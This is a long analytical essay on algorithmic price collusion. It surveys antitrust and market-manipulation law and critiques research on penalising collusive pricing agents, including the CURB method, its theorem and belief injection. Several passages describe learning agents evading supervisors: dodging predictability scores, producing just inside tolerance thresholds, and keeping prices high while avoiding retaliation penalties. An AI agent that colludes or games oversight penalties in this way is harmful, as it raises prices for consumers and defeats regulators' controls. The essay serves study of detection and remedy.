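EU law has a slightly wider rule with a similar limit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Later judgments require direct or indirect contact between competitors and leave each firm free to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In the 1993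 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

Independent learning algorithms that see only public prices appear to fall outside both rules. Harrington considers two managers who separately buy pricing software without foreseeing that the programs will collude. Neither manager has agreed to anything. A company is responsible for its employees' actions, but to treat its software as a party to an agreement, a court would have to find that the two programs understood each other's intentions, which Harrington doubts any court would do. The US Justice Department similarly wrote in 2017 that firms which independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to face antitrust liability.

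Years of published experiments have made it harder for managers to claim that they did not foresee high prices. But foreseeing high prices without communicating with rivals still does not amount to an agreement. A manager who expects rival software to keep prices high is in much the same position as a petrol station owner who expects rivals to follow a price increase.

### The Nasdaq dealers

The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd-eighth quotes in the early 1990s show what turns parallel prices into an antitrust case. Avoiding odd eighths doubled the minimum spread, so an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at the quoted prices lost at least $250 to the spread instead of $125. A dealer had little reason to offer a better quote, because brokers sent many orders to favoured dealers who promised to match the best price. Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings in May 1994,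 and dealers in several heavily traded shares, including Microsoft, abruptly began to use odd eighths.

Neither the pattern nor its sudden end proved an agreement. In 1996, however, the Justice Department sued 24 dealers under the Sherman Act, alleging that they followed a common quoting convention and made phone calls to pressure dealers who broke it. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to record and review a sample of their traders' calls. Dealers also paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

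Learning algorithms could produce the same quotes without any telephone calls. If each algorithm had learned that quoting an odd eighth led to lower profits, investors would pay the same wide spread, but the Justice Department would lack its best evidence, and recording calls would not narrow the spread.

### Manipulation by a single trader

Securities law offers another route because a trader can manipulate a market alone. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation largely by its effects. It covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Behaviour likely to have these effects also counts. A trader has a defence if it acted for legitimate reasons and in line with a market practice that regulators accept.

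This part of the definition requires neither an agreement nor proof of intent. Article 12 also covers a person, or persons acting together, who secure a dominant position over the supply of or demand for an asset in a way that fixes its price. A separate 2014 directive requires criminal penalties for serious manipulation, but only when it is intentional.

The Regulation is hard to apply to Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators. In the two-speculator example, the price reaches 1.50 under collusion and 1.667 under competition, both below the asset's true value of 2. A regulator would have to show that 1.667 was the normal price and that buying too little had "secured" the price of 1.50. Yet traders have no general duty to trade on everything they know, and they commonly buy slowly to limit price movements. The Regulation does not define "acting in collaboration", but the phrase is hard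 to apply to programs that react only to a market price.

The planning agents in Dou's later work inflated a price and then sold to trend followers, which is much closer to manipulation. A single agent with enough capital could breach Article 12 this way, so a regulator would not need to prove collusion.

US law depends more on the trader's state of mind. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that moves a price or creates active trading, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The broader ban in section 10(b) requires intent to deceive or manipulate, although many courts accept extreme recklessness instead.

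In 2014, the SEC charged the trading firm Athena Capital Research with manipulating closing prices through rapid trades in the last two seconds of the day. Sethi cites the competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who argue that executives reveal their intent when they name such an algorithm "Gravy" and adjust it to manipulate the market better. A program that discovered the strategy by itself would leave no such evidence of intent. The firm might still be reckless if its staff noticed what the program was doing and let it continue.

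Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that autonomous traders could discover both familiar and new forms of market abuse, including tacit collusion, without instructions to do so. In a summary for Oxford's law faculty blog, they say that rules based on intent and causation may stop working when nobody can fully explain or predict an algorithm's behaviour. They noted that most trading systems at the time still combined human and machine decisions.

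The problem with intent is most serious in US law and in European criminal law, since the main definition in Article 12 does not require intent. Causation is difficult to prove everywhere. If nine speculators each trade slightly less than they would under competition, the price may be wrong even though no single trader's restraint makes much difference.

### A shared tool fed with rivals' data

Competitors that use the same pricing tool may have the connection that independent learners lack. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels. The guests accuse the hotels of fixing room rates through Rainmaker, Cendyn's pricing software.

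According to the guests, each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its current, non-public prices and occupancy. The program combined these with the other hotels' data, calculated a rate for each hotel and loaded it into that hotel's booking system several times a day. Only selected staff could override the rates, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommended rates 90 percent of the time.

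Antitrust lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software supplier is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels forms the rim. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of such an agreement, partly because the hotels had adopted Rainmaker at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant conduct was the hotels' continuing use of the program, not when they signed up. It added that such software can change as it receives new data, so collusion could begin long after adoption.

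The court found several plus factors in the complaint. A casino-hotel normally has a strong reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019, occupancy allegedly fell 8 percent while room revenue rose about 22 percent. A Cendyn executive also urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Each hotel allegedly knew the others were supplying private data and receiving rates based on it.

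The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation for the hotels' restraint other than collusion. However, according to state reports they cite, the casinos' share of total revenue was about 72 percent in 2017 and 55 percent in 2019. If those figures are comparable, the hotels may have had less to gain from filling rooms cheaply.

In the simulated duopoly, each seller must learn from its own profits that undercutting does not pay. A program that sets both prices could instead calculate the monopoly price of 1.925 and recommend it to both sellers. No threat would be necessary unless a seller overrode the recommendation, so a test for retaliation might find nothing.

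The Third Circuit also considered the objection that its reasoning would make it illegal for petrol stations to use the same spreadsheet formula. It answered that the hotels had allegedly pooled private data and relied on one decision-maker. The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suggested replacing the algorithm with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every competitor and then tell each one what to charge, software probably may not either. By the same test, two people who work for different sellers and watch each other's public prices are acting lawfully.

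The ruling is the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The judges had to assume the allegations were true. They did not decide how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026).

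In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a similar case against Las Vegas hotels. The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because by the time of the Las Vegas appeal the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another and were challenging only the hotels' licensing agreements with Cendyn.

In its 2016 *Eturas* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered travel agencies that shared a Lithuanian booking platform. The platform's operator had sent agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting.

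### RealPage and the state laws

The Justice Department made similar allegations in 2024 when it sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to American landlords. It alleged that landlords set rents within 5 percent of the software's recommendations more than 85 percent of the time. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

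Two states have since passed laws on shared pricing tools. California's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among them, even if the software uses only public data. RealPage has challenged the New York law in court, arguing that it could apply to setting prices in Microsoft Excel.

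Both laws concern tools that serve more than one competitor. Two sellers that each train their own program on public prices remain outside them.

### Prohibiting certain algorithms

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not firms agreed to use them. Courts rely on evidence of communication because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but an expert could examine a program's strategy by reading the code, or by feeding the program chosen market conditions and recording its prices.

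To decide what to prohibit, researchers would first run many learning algorithms in simulated markets. They would then look for properties that appear when prices are above the competitive level but not when they are competitive. They would repeat the simulations with those properties banned to check whether high prices became rarer and competitive prices stayed the same.

Harrington's example is price matching. He knows of no theory of competition in which a seller matches its rival's price exactly. When a rival raises its price by 10 percent, a seller that is competing might raise its own by 5 percent. But a ban on matching would also apply to price cuts, so a seller could undercut a rival's discount but not match it. And *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* found schemes in which a seller's price does not depend on its rival's.

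Harrington judges a prohibition by its likelihood ratio, the probability that it catches a collusive algorithm divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. Even with a high ratio, most of the algorithms caught may be competitive if collusion is rare. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of collusive algorithms and 10 percent of competitive ones, a ratio of 9. If 50 of 1,000 algorithms are collusive, the test catches 45 of them along with 95 competitive ones, so about two thirds of the algorithms it catches are competitive.

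Harrington also acknowledges that experts may learn little from reading a neural network's code, and that they cannot test every combination of market conditions. A program that keeps learning may also have changed since it set the suspicious prices. He says it is an open question whether the proposal is practical, and he warns against banning every algorithm that reacts to rivals' past prices.

Since section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, Harrington would base the prohibition on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". Mazumdar's *Algorithmic Collusion: Reviving Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2022) also supports using section 5, because it can apply to a firm acting alone. But appeals courts have limited section 5 by treating tacit collusion as lawful.

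In a case against Amazon, the FTC alleges that a program called Project Nessie raised Amazon's price when it predicted that rivals would probably follow, and reversed the increase if they did not. According to Sethi, the judge let the claim proceed but treated such conduct as unlawful only if there was proof of anticompetitive intent. A firm might therefore avoid liability if its program learned the same strategy by itself.

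### The argument that existing law is enough

Sethi argues that section 1 already prohibits collusion between algorithms, including independent learners. On this view, ordinary tacit collusion is joint action that courts tolerate only because it is hard to prove and to remedy. Algorithms remove both problems, since experts can test a program, and a judge can order a firm to change it without setting prices or hiding them from customers. Using a collusive algorithm would then count as a "tacit agreement", a category that courts recognise but seldom apply without some sign of communication. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, also urges courts to revive this category, to stop firms from using shared tools that raise market prices.

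Sethi's main precedent is a case against US airlines that used a shared fare database to propose future increases. The airlines could postpone an increase until their rivals matched it, and they used codes in the database to link fares on different routes. Under a 1994 settlement, the airlines gave up these signals but continued to publish their fares. The judge did not have to regulate the fares themselves.

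The proposed evidence depends on the kind of software. Experts would check hand-written rules for any link between a seller's price and its rival's. For learning algorithms, they would run a copy in a simulated market to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. For shared tools, they would check whether average prices rise as more competitors subscribe. Sethi's remedies for learning algorithms include limiting their memory and adding a penalty for collusion to their reward.

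One objection is that the law should treat software and people alike, so if two petrol station owners may watch each other through binoculars, they may use an algorithm for the same purpose. Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, and that banning them would hinder competition as much as collusion. An algorithm also contains the rule for using that information, and a court can prohibit a collusive rule while leaving useful ones alone.

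That reply depends on telling the rules apart, and the tests for doing so are less reliable than Sethi suggests. A test that searches code for any reaction to a rival would also flag ordinary competition, because competing sellers respond to each other's prices too. Sethi treats such reactions as suspect because firms in a perfectly competitive market take the market price as given, but sellers of differentiated products do not.

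Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show two problems with running a copy of a learning algorithm. Their sellers also started price wars when a rival raised its price, and they lost most of their coordination with new partners. An expert who tested a copy against an unfamiliar rival could conclude that it was competing, even if it had kept prices high in the real market.

The test for shared tools has a different weakness, which is that prices might rise with the number of subscribers because the software forecasts demand better, or because firms subscribe when demand is growing. The German petrol study needed data on brand-level adoption decisions to address the second possibility, and a court would need comparable data.

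Both reforms also leave some of the harm unaddressed. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices across a market without collusion, and conclude that antitrust law cannot solve this problem. Spurious collusion presents the same difficulty because it involves no reward-punishment scheme for an expert to find.

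### What a designer would have to encode

Each legal test would require a different constraint on an agent, and different information to check it:

| Legal test | Constraint on the agent | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or concerted practice | No private data from rivals and no messages to them | The agent's inputs and outputs |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 | No trading that creates an artificial price | What the price would otherwise be |
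| US manipulation law | No trading in order to mislead or induce others | The purpose of a trade |
| Harrington's prohibition | No pricing rule with a banned property | The agent's policy |
| Sethi's test for learning algorithms | No reward-punishment scheme | The agent's policy and how rivals respond |

Current antitrust law is the least demanding standard, and a designer can meet most of its requirements with filters instead of a reward penalty. The filters must cover prices too, since a price can carry a message. Harrington recounts that in US spectrum auctions in the 1990s, the bidder Omnipoint used the last three digits of its bids to identify licences it wanted rivals to leave alone. A designer could prevent this by rounding prices. Two agents that passed every filter could still settle at a price of 1.78 in the simulated duopoly without breaking the law.

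Harrington's prohibition would be easy to turn into a penalty if the banned property were as simple as exact price matching. Sethi's test would be harder, because the designer would also have to choose which rivals to train and test the agent against. An agent could learn to avoid punishing those rivals and still keep prices high with others.

US manipulation law depends on a trader's purpose, which a record of trades does not show, so the designer has little to measure. The most obvious penalty under Article 12 is one for moving the price. It could push the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study towards collusion, because they collude by placing smaller orders, which move the price less.

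## Attempts to write the penalty into the reward

In the simulated duopoly, a designer knows the Nash price, so the simplest reward penalty is a charge for pricing above it:

r′ = r − λ × max(0, p − 1.473)

If both sellers raise their price by one cent from the Nash price of 1.473, each one's profit rises by about 0.0042, and each further cent adds less. If λ is above 0.42, the penalty for raising prices together is larger than the gain in profit, so both sellers get a lower reward at any shared price above 1.473 than at the Nash price.

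In a real market, the 1.473 threshold would be an estimate, and it would soon be out of date. Suppose both sellers' unit cost falls from 1 to 0.80. The Nash price drops to about 1.29, but the penalty still starts at 1.473, so the sellers can collude up to a price index of about 0.32 without being penalized. If the cost instead rises to 1.53, sellers that charged the new Nash price of 1.925 would be penalized 0.19 per round, more than their profit of 0.14.

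In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) proposed adding a penalty term to the Q-learning update and choosing its weight so that measured collusion is zero. They studied platforms that charge both buyers and sellers, and calculated the competitive benchmark from their own model. In that model, the collusive price on one side of the market can be lower than the competitive price, in which case a penalty on high prices would push that side's price in the wrong direction.

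A penalty should also depend on the size of the overcharge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on Harrington's 2005 model of a cartel that risks detection, in which fixed fines alone do not change the price the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that accumulate with the overcharge do lower that price, especially when detection is likely.

### Penalties triggered by the market outcome

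A supervisor that watches the whole market could look for signs of collusion without calculating a competitive price. Schlechtinger (2024), in *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, built one that looks for predictable pricing. Three PPO sellers offered the same product, which had a competitive price of 1.01 and a monopoly price of 1.50. Without the supervisor, they raised their prices for about twelve rounds, dropped them sharply and started again. The supervisor tried to predict each seller's next move and gave the seller a score from 0 (predictable, and so presumably collusive) to 1.

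Multiplying each seller's profit by its score did not stop the collusion. Depending on how the supervisor measured predictability, the sellers either kept up their cycles or priced almost at random. Overriding suspicious prices did not work either.

A rarer and much larger penalty had more effect. Sellers lost 10,000 points after a set number of predictable rounds, about 1,200 times a one-third share of the monopoly profit for one round. The cycles stopped, but prices stayed above the competitive level. They fell only when Schlechtinger also changed the market so that every customer bought the cheapest product. The penalty probably contributed to the fall, because unsupervised sellers had reached high prices under every customer preference tested.

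But predictability is a poor measure of collusion. A seller that charged 1.01 in every round would be perfectly predictable and get the worst possible score, while sellers whose prices jumped between 1.30 and 1.60 could escape the penalty.

An, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, went back to a competitive benchmark but used an algorithm to enforce it. They simulated two firms that choose how much to produce and an antitrust authority that is also a Q-learning agent. Each firm produces 0.333 under competition and 0.25 if the two maximise their joint profit. The authority observes both outputs and decides whether to pay for an audit, which reveals the firms' costs and lets it calculate the competitive output. According to the draft's introduction, the authority flags the firms when both outputs fall below a threshold, but the formal rule fines each firm based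 on its own output. The fine is 0.05, or 3.6 times what a firm gains per round from full collusion.

Without the authority, each firm produced 0.274, for a price index of about 0.71. With the authority, the index fell to zero or slightly below. But when the authority tolerated outputs down to 10/11 of the competitive level, the firms learned to produce about 0.30 each, close to that limit, and the index was about 0.40.

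The results were less clear-cut when each firm's cost varied at random between 0.75 and 1.25. A high-cost firm normally produces little, so it looks like a low-cost firm that is colluding. The authority audited low outputs more often, and high-cost firms responded by producing more than they would under competition. When the authority had a strong incentive to audit, firms earned about 6 to 7 percent less than they would have by competing normally.

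### CURB's penalty on reactions

Sivachandran and Paleja call their method CURB, for Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection. Its penalty requires no competitive benchmark. It divides the rival's recent prices into "defection" and "cooperation" and compares what the agent does after each:

r′ = r − λ × TV

TV = ½ × Σ | π(a after defection) − π(a after cooperation) |

π(a after defection) is the probability that the agent charges price a in the round after its rival defects, and the sum covers all 15 prices. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices do not overlap.

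Suppose an agent charges either 1.78 or 1.54. After cooperation it charges 1.78 in 90 percent of rounds, and after defection in 20 percent. TV is then 0.7, and with λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.35 per round. The experiments divide all profits by a seller's monopoly profit, so the loss is 35 percent of that profit.

In the experiments, a rival's price counts as a defection if it is below the median price over the last 500 rounds. The penalty applies only if the agent's average price is lower after defections than after higher prices from the rival. With several rivals, the penalty is based on the agent's strongest reaction to any one of them.

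### The theorem and the strength it requires

The paper's main theorem concerns what Abreu called a simple penal code, a reward-punishment scheme in the strict sense. It has a normal path of prices and, for each seller, a punishment path that begins whenever that seller deviates. According to the theorem, if λ is above a threshold λ* and the penalised learning process comes to rest at a simple penal code, that code contains no punishment.

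The theorem assumes two sellers, a finite number of prices and states, and no random pricing on the normal path. It also assumes that each agent's policy depends only on the current state, that the penalty uses the exact total variation (TV) distance, and that the test for defection is rarely wrong. The theorem does not show that learning will converge.

The threshold is

λ* = R / (ε − 2α), where ε = (1 − δ) × L / R

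R is the difference between the highest and lowest profit a seller can make in one round, L is the discounted profit that a punished seller loses, and α is the error rate of the defection test. ε is the smallest TV that a punishment of this severity can produce. An agent that gives up punishing saves at least λ × ε per round and loses at most R, so with an error-free test it should give up punishing when λ × ε exceeds R.

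Sivachandran and Paleja do not work out λ* for the duopoly, but the demand formula supplies the numbers. In units of monopoly profit, one round can bring a seller anything from 0.27 to 1.27, so R is about 1.0. (The paper's appendix gives the unit cost as zero, but its Nash price of 1.473 requires a cost of 1.) With a discount factor of 0.95 and a defection test that never errs, the thresholds are:

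| Punishment for a price cut | Lost profit, L | Smallest TV, ε | Required λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price forever | 6.8 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Average loss after a forced cut in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit | 0.6 | 0.03 | About 32 |
| Nash price for one round | 0.34 | 0.017 | About 58 |

The experiments used values of λ from 0.05 to 0.5. Since ε is at most 1, λ* is at least R, which is twice the strongest penalty tested. The theorem therefore covers none of the experiments. Mild punishments also require an extremely accurate defection test, with an error rate below 1 percent for the one-round punishment.

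Another problem, which the paper does not address, is that the proof compares whole policies, whereas Q-learning compares the prices available in one state. According to the proof, the penalty is the same whichever price the agent charges, so it does not change which price has the highest entry in the Q-table.

For an agent that uses Friedman's strategy, TV is 1. With λ at 0.5, the penalty lowers the value of keeping to the monopoly price from 20 to 10 and the value of undercutting from 13.8 to 3.8. Both fall by the same amount, so the monopoly price still has the higher value, and the same holds for the Nash price when the agent is punishing. A punishing policy could therefore survive at any λ, unless something other than comparing table entries leads the agent to abandon it.

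The penalty can still change what agents learn. It lowers an agent's value estimates only for the prices it is currently charging, so prices it has not tried recently look better by comparison. Part of the effect may therefore come from extra exploration, which can break up collusion between Q-learning sellers even without a penalty on retaliation. Subtracting the same amounts at random times would show how much of the effect comes from exploration.

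### Why the penalty needed invented experiences

An agent incurs no penalty if it always charges 1.925, whatever its rival does. Sivachandran and Paleja recognise that both agents could settle at that price. Either could then gain by undercutting the other, but agents that have stopped trying other prices would not discover this, so the collusion would be spurious.

The authors therefore added belief injection. Every 100 rounds, each agent updates its table with five invented experiences in which it undercuts and its rival does not retaliate. The aim is to raise the agent's estimate of what undercutting is worth. The results in the two-seller market, from 20 runs of three million rounds for each treatment, were:

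| Treatment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Penalty and injection, λ = 0.05 | Similar to no treatment |
| Penalty and injection, λ = 0.10 | Partly reduced |
| Penalty and injection, λ = 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Penalty and injection, λ = 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Penalty alone, λ = 0.20 | Partly reduced |
| Injection alone | Close to no treatment |

At the two higher strengths, both sellers charged almost exactly the Nash price. Sellers trained under two platform display rules and then tested without them also had low profit gains, of 0.07 and 0.04.

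Injection alone probably failed because the rival still retaliated, so the results of real price cuts kept conflicting with those of the invented ones. With both injection and the penalty, the real and invented results match. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, cited by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, found that updating the estimates for prices not charged was enough to bring short-sighted sellers to competitive prices. CURB's sellers take future profits into account, which may be why they needed the penalty as well.

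The invented experiences also mean that CURB needs more information. Sivachandran and Paleja say that the method needs only the competitors' observed actions. This is true of the penalty, but the injected profits come from the market's demand formula. A real firm would have to estimate what it would earn at prices it had not charged. This is still easier than calculating the Nash price, because the firm would not need to know its rival's costs.

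The full method also worked in other simulated markets. The theorem covers only two sellers, but with three, λ = 0.5 brought the profit gain close to zero, while λ = 0.2 reduced collusion only partly. When firms chose quantities instead of prices, λ = 0.5 eliminated the extra profit. DQN sellers, which use neural networks, colluded substantially less at every λ tested.

### Whether CURB refutes the claim

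CURB is the best available evidence that a reward term can capture tacit collusion. Its penalty depends on one agent's policy and the prices that agent can see, and prices in the treated markets fell to the competitive level. But the penalty was not the only cause of this drop, and the experiments did not include the conditions in which retaliation would be hardest to distinguish from competition.

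One such condition is a change in costs. The paper's claim that the penalty never applies to Nash pricing is correct if the Nash price is constant. If both sellers' cost instead switched between 1 and 1.20 every 100 rounds, the Nash price would switch between about 1.47 and 1.65. Two sellers that always charged the current Nash price would nearly always follow a low price with a low price and a high price with a high one. TV would be close to 1, as it is for Friedman's strategy. With λ = 0.5, the penalty would take about three quarters of a seller's profit in the low-cost rounds.

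TV also doesn't depend on the size of a reaction. An agent that responds to a price cut by lowering its price from 1.78 to 1.74 gets the same penalty as one that lowers it to 1.43. A shop that matches a rival's discount to keep its customers would also get the full penalty, and could avoid it by leaving its own price high.

Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that choosing a defection test takes knowledge of the market, and suggest three alternatives to the median. A designer could flag departures from a known cooperative path, actions that can never earn more than the Nash profit, or rounds in which a seller earned unusually more than its rivals. They regard the choice as an advantage, because a designer could target only the coordination that harms outsiders. But the designer would first need the information the penalty was supposed to supply, namely which reactions are part of that harmful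 coordination.

The paper also states that it assumes a punishment scheme, based on Calvano and colleagues' results, and has not established that one exists. It leaves open whether its signal would be useful if something else sustained the high prices. This concern is more than theoretical, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no such scheme when they ran frozen-policy tests in the same duopoly.

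In CURB's experiments, a seller trained with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5 held its price when the researchers forced the other seller to cut. The penalty had removed the reaction. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone left some of the extra profit. If it also removed the reaction at 0.2, the remaining profit cannot have depended on retaliation. But the paper reports the forced price cut only at 0.5, so the penalty at 0.2 may have been too weak to remove the reaction.

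### One firm adopting the penalty alone

All the agents in the CURB experiments trained with the method, and all of Schlechtinger's sellers had the same supervisor, but a firm acting alone can change only its own software. Schlechtinger lists the shared supervisor as a limitation, because the results could differ if competitors implemented the penalty in different ways.

In a duopoly, one adopter could be enough to end collusion sustained by mutual threats, because its rival could then undercut it without triggering retaliation. The adopter would bear the cost, since a seller that keeps charging the monopoly price while its rival undercuts it earns less than it would at the Nash price.

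Even then, prices might not fall all the way to the Nash level. Suppose the adopter charges the same price in every round, and so incurs no penalty, while its rival always charges the price that maximizes its own profit for that round. The adopter does best by charging about 1.63, because the rival then charges about 1.54. The adopter earns 0.24 and the rival 0.29, and the price index is about 0.25. The penalty has made the adopter a price leader, and the rival gains more from this than the adopter does. Prices stay above the Nash level without either seller threatening the other.

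A firm can sometimes profit by retraining its software when its rivals do not. The learner in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* did so, usually by competing harder, but it was maximising profit with no penalty, and its rival could not adapt.

A firm earns more without the penalty, whether or not its rival adopts it. Two sellers with ordinary software each earn about 0.32 at their usual price of 1.78. In the price-leader example, if only one firm adopts the penalty, it earns 0.24 and its rival earns 0.29. If both adopt it and end up at the Nash price, each earns 0.22. Widespread use of the penalty would therefore probably require a court order, a regulation or a supplier that builds it into its product.

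## High prices with no threat to penalise

The price leader in the last example keeps prices above the Nash level without threatening anyone. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar arrangement can push prices much higher. In its model, one seller uses a standard learning algorithm, while the other picks its price at random, with the same odds in every round, whatever its rival does. Customers can pay about three quarters of the monopoly price, and neither seller could earn more by changing its strategy.

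Learning errors can also raise prices without threats. Some of these errors disappear with a better algorithm, which would make a penalty unnecessary.

### A learner against random prices

The market is simpler than the logit duopoly. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. In each round, buyers demand one unit at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. They buy from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the demand if their prices are equal. Prices rise in steps of 1/k, and the Nash price is at most 2/k, or 0.02 with 100 possible prices.

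The first seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival actually charged. Under a no-regret algorithm, average regret per round shrinks to zero against any rival.

Suppose the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25 on average. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, because the learner has no reason to set a low price when its rival's price is often high.

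The second seller can do better by choosing its odds more carefully. Suppose it charges more than p with probability 0.368/p, for every p from 0.368 to just below 1. The learner then earns the same at all of these prices:

| Learner's price | Rounds in which the rival charges more | Learner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.37 |
| Just below 1 | 37% | 0.37 |

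A tiny increase in the odds of the highest prices makes the learner favour a price just below 1. The second seller then undercuts it in about 63 percent of rounds, at an average price of 0.58, and also earns 0.37. The learner sells in the other rounds at almost the monopoly price. Customers pay 0.74 on average.

The figure 0.368 is 1/e. If the learner earned some other amount v, the second seller would earn v × ln(1/v), which is largest at v = 1/e. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found matching values numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices, but they have not proved that the match holds for every number of prices.

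Their theorem covers many more strategies and guarantees much less. It has three steps:

1. Against uniformly random prices, the learner's best price is at least 0.20, so the second seller can always earn at least 6/625 per round, or about 0.01.
2. If the second seller earns c per round by any strategy at all, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds.
3. The learner could therefore have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, and because it has no regret, it does earn at least that.

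So high revenue for the second seller implies some revenue for the learner. But if c is 0.01, c²/8 is about 0.00001, and in a market with 100 prices the guaranteed average price is below 0.02, the upper limit on the Nash price. The theorem shows that prices do not fall towards zero as the price steps get finer, but the evidence that they come near the monopoly level is numerical.

The result also relies on customers buying at any price up to 1. The paper's extension to logit demand also keeps total sales fixed. In Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, where customers can choose not to buy, the price leader reached a price index of only about 0.25.

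The two algorithms are approximately a Nash equilibrium, because neither seller has a reason to switch algorithms. The learner already charges a price that is best against the second seller's odds, and since those odds never change, nothing the learner does now can affect later rounds. For the second seller, the argument requires that the learner have no calibrated regret, meaning that it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that against such a learner, no strategy earns more in the long run than the best fixed odds.

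If both sellers used learners with no calibrated regret, prices would fall to the Nash level. With 100 possible prices, each seller would then earn at most 0.01 per round. Either could raise its profit to about 0.12 by switching to uniformly random prices, which would also raise its rival's profit to about 0.25.

A penalty on retaliation would take away almost none of these sellers' reward, because the second seller's prices never depend on its rival's and the learner eventually charges nearly the same price in every round.

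### Estimates that go wrong together

The sellers in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* are much less successful at maximising profit. In one of its examples, two sellers with no costs each charge either 0.50 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and a seller's profit is:

| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

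Each seller earns more at the low price, whatever its rival charges. The sellers have no memory and give no weight to future profit, so they can neither make threats nor respond to them.

Suppose both sellers charge 2, and each estimates that this price earns about 1. Occasional experiments with 0.50 earn 1.25, and eventually one seller's estimate for 0.50 exceeds its estimate for 2. That seller switches, its rival's profit at 2 drops to zero, and the rival soon switches too. Both now earn 0.625, so their estimates for 0.50 fall. They rarely charge 2 now, so their estimates for it stay close to what it earned when both charged it. Both return to 2 at almost the same time, so neither learns that charging 2 alone earns nothing.

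In their paper, Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each seller's profit depends on both prices.

More experimentation would break the link, but the amount needed might be impractical. In another of the paper's games, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool, which grows by 80 percent before they divide it equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money. The exploration rate is the share of rounds in which players choose at random. Unless it is about 67 percent or higher, players who start with the same estimates can go on contributing at least half of the time. Researchers usually set this rate at 10 percent or less.

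Updating the estimates for both prices after every round works better, because sellers that both charge 0.50 then record that a price of 2 would have earned nothing. When one price is best whatever the rival does, as in this game, a seller that updates this way learns that price against any rival algorithm, so one firm could make the change alone. But the paper's result for markets with many prices requires every seller to make it.

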